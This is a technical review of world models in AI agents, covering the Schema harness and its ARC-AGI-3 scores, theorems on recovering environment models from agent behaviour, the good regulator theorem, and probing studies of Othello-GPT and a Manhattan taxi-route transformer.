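The numerator sums over the levels the agent completed, and the denominator sums over all levels. The score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. An agent that finishes every level in twice the human number of actions gets 25%. One that matches people on the first five levels of a six-level game but fails the last gets 15/21, or 71%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, and neither do calculations done outside the game.

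A score of 100% is better than a typical person would get, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses another 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and reserves 55 fully private ones for its annual contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanisms. When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private set.

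### How Schema writes, tests and uses its program

Schema is a harness, the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. The language model itself doesn't change during play. What it learns about a game goes into a program P, which it keeps in a file:

(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

The program predicts the next observation ôₜ₊₁ from the current observation oₜ and an action aₜ. Its internal state zₜ serves as a hidden state, holding anything relevant that the screen doesn't currently show.

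To test the program, the harness replays the history H and lists every step where the prediction was wrong:

M(P, H) = { i : ôᵢ₊₁ ≠ oᵢ₊₁ }

Zeng and colleagues call this certification, and a program passes if the list is empty. The replay normally covers all earlier levels too, so it shows when a fix for the latest surprise has broken an older prediction.

The agent then plans by running the program on its own predictions, which uses no actions in the game. The agent chooses a search method and sets a target, which may be winning the level, reaching an intermediate point, or reaching a position where it can test a rule it is unsure about.

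Finally, the harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it cancels the rest of the plan and shows the language model what happened. L* also learns from counterexamples, but its teacher can find one anywhere in the machine, while Schema finds only those on the routes it takes.

In the game LS20, for example, the player carries a key that must match the goal in shape and colour. The third level has a tile that changes the key's colour, and the program has no rule for it. When the player touches the tile, the program predicts that the key will stay orange, but it turns blue. The harness drops the remaining actions. In a replay, the program gets 138 of the 139 recorded steps right and fails on the last. The language model adds a rule for the tile, and in the next replay the program gets all 139 right. A breadth-first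 search, which tries shorter plans before longer ones, then finds a 15-step route to the goal after looking at 795 distinct states.

A single change from orange to blue doesn't settle what the tile does, however. At least three rules would pass the replay:

| Rule for the tile | Orange key becomes | Blue key becomes |
|---|---|---|
| It paints every key blue | blue | blue |
| It swaps orange and blue | blue | orange |
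| It moves the key one step round a cycle of colours | blue | some third colour |

Touching the tile again with a blue key would tell them apart, and the agent can search for a way to reach that position. But if the goal requires a blue key, the agent can win the level without finding out.

### Results on the public games

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with the coding tools that the models' developers supply, Claude Code and Codex. These already let a model keep notes and run programs. The scores are for all 25 public games:

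| Model | Coding tool | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

In the official basic harness, which provides no tools, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. With Fable 5, Schema finished all 183 levels using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. The 99.2% score comes from one model, whereas an earlier announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026), reported a similar score after rerunning the weaker games with a second model and keeping the better result.

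The models' training data ends before the full release in March 2026, so they are unlikely to have memorised most of the games. But three of the games had been public since a July 2025 preview, so the models may have seen them. Schema's developers could also study all 25 public games. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public set as a measure of general ability, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves.

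To see which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| Prose notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No certification | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| No checking of predictions during a plan | 52.4% |

In the game CN04, the player has to fit pieces together by their connectors, and one piece changes shape as it grows. The agent finished the fifth level in 279 actions with a program, compared with 1,219 with prose notes. The program let it list the possible arrangements and test each for overlaps, whereas with prose notes it kept reconsidering how the connectors worked.

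In AR25, where the player moves shapes and mirrors, the agent without certification rewrote a rule to explain the third level. The new rule matched only one of the 16 recorded steps from the first level, while the old rule had matched all 16. Full Schema's last program for this game matched 267 of 268 steps. The agent may act on a program even if it has failed the replay.

The largest drop, to 52.4%, came from letting plans continue after a failed prediction. In LS20, one such agent believed that it could reuse refuelling stations. The first move of a 43-action plan showed a used station disappearing, but the agent took the other 42 actions anyway, went back for fuel that wasn't there, and ran out of energy. Over the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had failed. The score penalises wasted actions heavily, so the drop doesn't mean that the agent's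 programs were worse.

All four reduced versions did worse, but their order is less certain. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) ran one unchanged harness ten times on 20 of these games, and its scores had a standard deviation of about four points. Gaps of three or four points between versions could therefore easily be chance.

### Text puzzles and a large maze

Schema was also useful in two environments that look nothing like ARC-AGI-3's coloured grids. DiG-bench, which Ruairidh Battleday and colleagues released in August 2026, has 70 text games in which the player must discover hidden rules with few lives and a limited number of steps. Zeng and colleagues used the 21 public ones, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and ran each setting three times. These are the average numbers of games won:

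| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

Schema won all 21 games in one of the runs at maximum effort. Its advantage over the basic harness shrank from more than ten games to about two as reasoning effort increased, partly because neither could win more than 21. In the hardest of the seven tiers, across all effort levels, Schema won 17 of 27 attempts and the basic harness won five.

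MazeBench, which Jonathan and David Pappas released in July 2026, is a three-dimensional maze with 256 rooms and 100 gems. In 36 hours and 27,819 actions, Astra with Schema collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms. The median for the 50 best human players was 29 gems and 137 rooms, though the best of them collected 80 gems. After 20,673 actions, Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 in Codex.

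Schema's run shows how a rule can outlast the model's memory of learning it. On ice, the player slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. The agent saw this at action 2,629, wrote a rule for it, and confirmed the rule with nine more moves. Almost 25,000 actions later, it came to another icy room. By then the harness had repeatedly condensed the conversation to fit the model's context, but the rule was still in the program. The agent added the new room's layout without changing any existing functions, searched for a route, and reached the gem in 38 moves, with the program correctly predicting the result of each one.

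### How much of the score belongs to the harness

The same model's score rose from 58.7% to 99.2%, so it is unclear what such a score measures. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a specialised harness contains its engineers' understanding of the games, and that a general intelligence shouldn't need one. As evidence, it cites a harness that researchers at Duke University developed using three public games. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness raised the score on a variant of another game, TR87, from 0% to 97.1%, but the score on BP35 stayed at 0%. ARC Prize therefore gave every model on its official leaderboard the same short prompt and no tools.

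In July 2026, OpenAI objected that this plain setup was also a harness, and a bad one for its models. The setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, in which the model continues from a summary. These changes gave the model no information about the games, but Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

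GPT-6 Astra gave the clearest measurement of this effect, because ARC Prize ran it both ways on the semi-private games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction. Each figure is the best of six effort settings. The standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, while the adapter's lowest score was 96.7%, with reasoning effort set to "none". At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

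So Astra got a nearly perfect score on harder, hidden games without a harness that made it write and test programs, though it did write something close to programs. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes reduced each game to a compact symbolic model in its own shorthand. In a game of sliding mechanisms, Astra identified each mechanism by its colour number and wrote one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In other notes, it recorded the position of each control, the length of each mechanism, or the direction the player was facing.

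When ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, Astra wrote programs. In a maze with guards, it built separate solvers for the maze, combat and moving patrols, along with a script that compared its predictions with what it observed. Astra came up with much of this arrangement unprompted, whereas Schema's designers had to supply it as tools.

ARC Prize now reports scores from both the standard harness, where a model has to choose what to remember, and the adapter, which gives it the memory its makers designed for it. Schema has no published score on the hidden games, so its 99.2% isn't comparable with either of Astra's figures. DiG-bench and MazeBench are better evidence that Schema's method is general, since its tools work there with only a new adapter for each game's inputs and outputs.

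Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether models can do the engineers' job of building harnesses. Models from seven families each built complete harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, tried them on five games, and revised them twice. The researchers then scored every version on 20 other games. Some of the 27 harnesses scored nearly 100% and others scored zero. The average before revision was about 25%. The revisions added 8.4 points on the five practice games but only 2.8 on the other 20, and the 2.8-point gain could be due to chance. Harnesses that people helped to design had already reached 100% on the public games with some of the same models.

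*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% with the provider adapter by December 2026. The annual contest is harder in a different way, because entrants can't use the large commercial models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an entrant's paper, says that each system must play the hidden games on a single GPU, within nine hours and without a network connection. The entrant's system scored 16.53. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December with 72.56%.

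A team from Tufa Labs had also won a preview contest in 2025, with 12.58% on an earlier set of games. Its network learned which actions would change the screen and then tried many of them. One of the top systems in 2026 works much more like Schema. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes its agents, which test ideas about a game with short bursts of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. The system runs on a compressed open model and scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, which is a different measure from the final result.

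### Why a program that fits can fail on the next level

A program could pass certification by storing the entire history and looking up each answer, but it would predict nothing new. Matching the record is therefore useful only if the program is much more compact than the record. In MazeBench, Schema's program had 2,012 lines after about 20,000 actions, or roughly one line for every ten actions.

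Solomonoff's prior gives shorter programs more weight by a fixed formula. Schema instead relies on the language model's sense of which rules are likely, which often works well. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compared people who thought aloud while playing the public games with several language-model agents. Schema's agents correctly described about 10% of the mechanisms before they first took effect, compared with 4% for people, who may not have voiced everything they understood. One Schema agent understood a game by comparing it to Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours.

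A sensible guess can still go beyond the evidence. In one DiG-bench game, the agent must find the rule for which strings of the letters a, b, c and d are acceptable. On the third level, Schema learned that "a" was acceptable and guessed that the string must end in a. "ba" was not acceptable, so it guessed that the string must also start with a. Then "ac" turned out to be acceptable, and it switched to "more a's than b's". Three more strings fit this rule, and it then classified all eight strings in the level's quiz correctly.

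But a rule that the string must contain an a and have at least twice as many a's as b's gives the same answers for all 12 of the agent's queries and all eight quiz strings. The two rules disagree about "aabab", which has three a's and two b's. The agent's rule is simpler and so the better guess, but its perfect record is not evidence for it over the other rule. On a later level with longer strings, an agent could lose a life by applying the wrong one.

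New levels make this worse because they can contain mechanisms that no earlier level had. When one of the LS20 agents reached level five, its program had passed all 252 replay checks, but those steps all came from levels one to four. The conditions for winning are even harder to infer. The agent sees each level completed only once, so after four levels it has four examples of success. A rule based on anything those four winning moves had in common, even by coincidence, would fit the record.

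An agent can also win without correcting its mistakes. In successful language-model runs, Liu and colleagues counted 593 false conclusions about how a game worked and found later corrections for 451. They found no sign that the other 142 were corrected, so nearly a quarter of the false beliefs may have lasted to the end of a winning run. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that the agent's model was good enough for the routes it took. Partly for this reason, AutumnBench tests agents with direct questions about the environment.

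Certification also depends on the games being deterministic, a property ARC Prize lists among the benchmark's limits. If a lamp lights at random half the time, a program that predicts a definite result won't match a long record unless it memorises the random outcomes. The program would have to output probabilities, as Solomonoff's environments do, and the agent would have to judge it by the probability it assigned to the record. PoE-World, a 2025 system by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues, takes this approach by combining many small programs into one probabilistic model.

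Checking each prediction during play limits the damage from a wrong rule, because the agent discovers the error after one bad step instead of 42. That is enough in ARC-AGI-3, where an agent that gets stuck can restart the level, though this uses up some actions. Checking doesn't protect the agent when the first wrong prediction is about a step it can't undo.

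## Recovering a model from an agent's behaviour

Anyone can read the rules in Schema's program, but most trained agents contain nothing like that. A neural network may choose an action from a state and a goal without having had to predict anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if such an agent does well enough on a range of multi-step goals, its choices determine an approximate model of its environment. They also gave a procedure that extracts the model from those choices alone.

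### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the environment's full state, that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The table of these probabilities is then a complete model of the environment.

The simplest goal is for some state or action to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these that the agent must achieve in order, and its depth is the length of the list. A composite goal consists of several lists, and the agent has to complete only one. For example, a maintenance robot might achieve its goal either by repairing a machine step by step or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm.

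An agent here is a rule that takes the history and a goal and returns one definite action. It has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every composite goal of depth n or less,

P(the agent achieves it) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must succeed at least 30% of the time. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent chooses, so the agent doesn't have to plan or have consistent preferences.

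### Finding where the choice switches

Suppose the three-state box has a glass lid, so the agent can see its state, and button A has worn out. In state 0, A now moves the box to state 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise does nothing. To recover the 0.7, we offer the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Press A first. Then, over the next ten presses of A in state 0, have the box move at most k times.
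- Press B first. Then, over the next ten presses of A in state 0, have the box move more than k times.

The agent can't influence how often the button works, so its first press amounts to a bet. We ask for that first press at different values of k:

| k | Chance of at most k moves | Chance of more than k moves | Better first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |
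| 8 | 85% | 15% | A |

A perfect agent switches from B to A at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. In general, the switch comes at the median number of moves, which differs from the average by at most one. The goal has a depth of 21, with one step for the first press and two for each of the ten trials (getting to state 0 and pressing A, then seeing the required result).

An imperfect agent may switch elsewhere. With δ = 0.5, it can take the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This allows either press at k = 6 and k = 7, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate P̂ is never more than

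|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5 and goals of depth 101, which allow 50 trials, the error bound is about 0.07 if δ is 0 and 0.1 if δ is 0.5. So an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could must still carry fairly accurate information about its environment. Even with δ = 0.99, the bound is 0.07 if the agent keeps to that failure rate at a depth of 10,001. For nearly perfect agents and long goals, the formula overstates the error, which shrinks roughly as 1/n.

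Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model. With 50 trials, a binary search finds each switch in about six questions, so an environment with 20 states and five actions would take about 12,000 questions. The agent only has to give its first action for each goal, without carrying the goal out. It needs to be competent only at the goals the procedure uses.

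### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

An agent that cares only about the next state can act optimally without knowing any of the probabilities. Suppose an optimal agent's goal is for the lamp to be lit after one press, and it presses A rather than B. This shows that A is at least as likely as B to light the lamp, but the chances could be 90% for A and 20% for B, or 1% for both.

Richens and colleagues prove that even a complete list of such an agent's choices, covering every state and every set of target states, puts no limit on any transition probability. Their proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal and any list of choices is consistent with any transition probabilities. The ten-trial goals avoid this problem by making the agent compare a button's success rate with k out of ten instead of with another button's success rate.

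### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount. They used a simpler version of the procedure, which offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures and finds the lengths at which the agent switches. These are some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

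| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Depths beyond 50 helped little, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

All the agents broke the theorem's assumption because they failed completely at some goals at every depth, however long they had trained. This made δ equal to 1, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

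These agents were an easy test, though, because each had built an explicit model from its training steps and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

Complete failure at some goals is normal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, no failure rate below 1 can hold for it at every depth. They therefore look for guarantees about single transitions. If the agent has failure rate δ on goals that depend only on one transition, with n trials, the error for that transition is at most

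1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With a probability of 0.5 and 50 trials, the newer bound is about 0.01 for a perfect agent and 0.04 for one with δ = 0.1, while the older bound is 0.07 for both. The newer bound's second term doesn't shrink as trials are added, so the older bound is tighter for very long goals.

Lu and colleagues certify a transition by comparing the range implied by the agent's choices with the true probability, so anyone using the method must already know that probability or have a good estimate of it. This makes the method more useful for auditing an agent in a simulator than for learning about an unknown environment. In a maze with 625 cells, the agent took nearly the best route to a key and a door that the researchers had placed at certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

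Behaviour alone can also mislead an observer when an agent does badly. For any set of goals at which the agent falls short, there is provably a false environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who assumes competence would then recover the wrong environment.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem is of little use for rare events. A transition with a probability of 0.01 has a 61% chance of not happening in 50 trials, so a perfect agent always bets on the low side and the estimate is zero. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without knowing about an accident that happens once in a hundred tries. The theorem doesn't cover accidents that the agent can't recover from, because it assumes that every state is reachable from every other.

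Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, because anyone could work out the probabilities from its entries. Researchers who probe a network's activations are looking for something more specific, the network's internal representation of its environment.

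The recovered model describes the real environment only because the agent succeeds in it. If we assume instead that the agent chooses well according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, including any mistaken ones.

The theorem also applies only to agents that are good at many goals. MuZero pursues only one, the reward in its game, so the theorem is consistent with the finding that MuZero plays well but predicts the results of unfamiliar actions poorly.

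### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that can't see the full state. For an agent that randomises, the procedure looks at which first press is more likely. This works only if δ is below 1/2. An agent that flipped a fair coin between the two bets would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. With N trials, which need a depth of 2N + 1, the error is at most

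√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For a probability of 0.5 and 50 trials, the bound is about 0.11 if δ is 0 and 0.18 if δ is 0.4. The original bound for agents that don't randomise gives 0.07 and 0.09.

The same bound holds when the states are hidden, even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. Suppose we cover the worn-out box so that the agent sees nothing. If it presses buttons at random, it will sooner or later have pressed A in state 0 ten times, and the box will have moved with the same probabilities as before. There is no penalty for taking a long time, so after the first press, random pressing is as good as any strategy. The agent only has to make the right bet at the start, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.

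But an agent couldn't have learned from the covered box which bet was right, because nothing it observed there depended on the probability. Cifuentes points out that a perfect agent in such an environment wouldn't need to know the transition probabilities if goals referred only to observations, but leaves open which ones it would need in less extreme cases.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most 25 successes in 50 trials" combines about 600 trillion sequential goals, one for each order of successes and failures that satisfies it. A choice between one run of successes and one run of failures needs only two. If the probability of success is 0.3, a perfect agent would rather bet on three failures in a row (34%) than on one success (30%), but would rather bet on one success than on four failures in a row (24%). From those two choices, we can infer that the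 probability is between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, if the agent doesn't randomise and δ is below 1/2.

### Adapting to a changed environment

Even an exact table of transition probabilities can leave out what causes what within a single time step. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together. The lamp's circuit might drive the buzzer, or the buzzer's circuit might drive the lamp, and the table would be the same either way. An agent can achieve every goal in this environment without knowing which circuit drives the other. The difference matters once somebody changes the wiring, because cutting the lamp's circuit would silence the buzzer in the first case but not in the second.

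*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. The agent makes a single decision, such as betting on whether a buzzer will sound, and the theorem uses its best decision after each change. The changes include fixing a variable at one value, swapping its values, and picking at random among several such changes. In almost all environments, the optimal decisions determine every direct and indirect cause of the agent's payoff, how these causes are connected, and their probabilities. The proof adjusts the odds of one change against another until the best decision flips.

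If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an agent with a nearly correct causal model can adapt with only small losses. Together, the two theorems imply that adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

The causal theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This is true of a bet or a diagnosis, but not of pressing a button. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. It also notes that all these theorems treat the agent as a function of a known task or environment. An agent that has only its own history must work out which situation it is in, so whatever it knows about the environment has to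 be in its memory.

### Regulators and doorstops

The claim that control requires a model goes back at least to *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). In that paper, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the two together produce an outcome. The regulator is optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning that they vary as little as possible. If it sometimes responded to the same state with two actions that led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it needs only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator is then a function from states to actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

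This is a very weak sense of "model". As Richens and colleagues point out, the function could give the same action for every state, so a regulator that ignored the system would qualify. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, although they considered these unnecessarily complex.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every good regulator by changing what counts as having a model. They count an agent as a good regulator if it and its environment stay within a set of good conditions. An observer can always attribute beliefs to any such agent that change consistently with its actions and observations and imply that its goal is satisfied.

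Suppose the agent that alternates A and B on the original box, starting from state 0, has the goal of keeping the lamp dark. The observer can say the agent believes the box is in state 0 before each press of A and in state 1 before each press of B. These beliefs are always correct, but they would fit equally well with any other box in which the same two moves worked, whatever pressing A twice did.

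Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop succeeds at holding a door open, but it has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects has beliefs that depend on the evidence. In their view, a model always depends partly on the observer who attributes it. Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem yields numbers that anyone can check against the environment, but it requires far more of the agent.

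### Can capable agents do without models?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps sensing its surroundings can react to what is there, so it doesn't need an internal copy that might be wrong. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical review of the same name, quotes Brooks as saying that critics often faulted the paper for "advocating absolutely no representation". Brooks was mainly rejecting the narrower assumption that a robot needs an objective model of the world in which it identifies and tracks separate objects. In *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, Müller (2007) judged the approach promising for intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones. Virgo and colleagues add that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with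 no apparent model.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents", and they see this as a reason to build explicit models. The theorem rules out an agent that handles long and varied goals without having, in some form, the information that a model of its environment contains, but it doesn't establish that explicit models work better. The information could be spread across a policy's responses to different goals, with no central store of objects, so a machine built on Brooks's principles could satisfy the theorem.

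Even that conclusion depends on goals that force the agent to commit early. With the worn-out button, the agent must choose its first press before it sees whether A works. If it could try the button fifty times before placing its bet, it could start out ignorant and learn by testing the box, much as Brooks recommended. Richens and colleagues mention the risk of death as one reason an agent might have to succeed without repeated attempts. They also expect that agents will need to learn as they go in environments too complex to model in advance. A cleaning robot doesn't need to know beforehand where a chair is, because it can bump into the chair and turn round, but a robot deciding whether to cross a busy road can't safely find out by trying.

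## Good predictions from a wrong map

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that succeeds at many different goals must have a model of its environment. A sequence model is trained only to predict the next item in a record that somebody else's actions produced. Researchers have trained such models on board games, taxi rides and planetary orbits, then looked inside them for the board, the street map or the law of gravity. Nearly all of these models predict well, but the researchers disagree about what else the models have learned.

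### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of moves. They gave the network, Othello-GPT, neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they trained it without any games that began with one particular opening move.

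They used probes to look for the board. A probe is a small separate model that learns to read some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. A linear probe, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that a linear probe also works if it labels each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, instead of by colour.

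A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations partway through the calculation until the probe's output showed a board with one square altered. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Changing the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even on boards that no legal game could reach, so Othello-GPT computes a board and uses it to predict moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found the board layout in seven other language models that they trained on the game, with up to 99% accuracy.

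### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is, by itself, weak evidence of a map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game like Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A predictor that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is illegal only once it is full.

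Their main test used taxi trips in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes under varying traffic, and on random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. A linear probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

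The researchers then introduced two stricter measures based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about finite machines. As with L*'s rows and causal states, two histories count as the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. The compression measure tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction measure uses histories that lead to different states and tests whether the model allows the continuations that set them apart. On the three-state box, compression would compare AA with B, which both lead to state 2. Distinction would compare A with no press, which lead to different states even though the lamp is dark after both.

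A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. For compression, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history and counted a failure if the model ruled out any of them after the other. For detours, they replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones and checked whether the whole route stayed on real streets:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (share of real differences found) | Valid, no detours | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 75% detours |
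|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk model gets a perfect compression score if the test covers only the next turn. Its failures appear on longer continuations, so next-turn accuracy did not reveal them.

The distinction score is too strict for the other two models. A perfect predictor of shortest routes gives almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would score badly even with a perfect map. The detour test avoids this problem because it only requires the model to stay on real streets. Both models trained on shortest routes failed it.

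Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other roads. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering Manhattan's street map.

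### A good map and a lost position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. They averaged the activations at each intersection to get a code for it. For 99.6% of intersections, this code identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time on new rides.

The researchers then edited the position. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they replaced the code for its intersection with the code for another one, from which a different turn leads to the same destination. The model chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted the code for a random intersection and 0% when they made no edit.

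The model also encodes the streets, though less reliably. When the researchers inserted an intersection's code and gave the model a turn to take, the code that grew most was that of the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. The correct code was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to the model losing track of its position on this map. The model packs more than 4,500 codes into a space of a few hundred dimensions, so the codes overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current position weakens, and the code for another intersection can become stronger. The model then predicts a turn that is legal at that other intersection. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes, so in many of these errors the predicted turn is also legal at the current intersection.

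A model can also get a low compression score after correctly merging two routes that lead to the same intersection. In all 146 pairs of routes inspected, the activations gave the correct shared intersection after both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination farther away, with the two routes unchanged, lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. The model made its errors later, in the long continuation.

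As a check, the researchers strengthened the code for the true position after every move. The share of ordinary long rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two-thirds of the failures. With forced detours, the share rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, which removed only about a quarter. Losing track of its position explains part of the model's trouble with detours, but this test doesn't show that it explains all of that trouble.

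### Orbits without gravity

A year after the taxi study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a different question: when a trained network learns something new from a few examples, does it generalise according to the true state of the world? Their inductive bias probe works like this when there are finitely many states:

1. Choose the states to test for, and label each one 0 or 1 at random.
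2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences, each with the label of the state it leads to.
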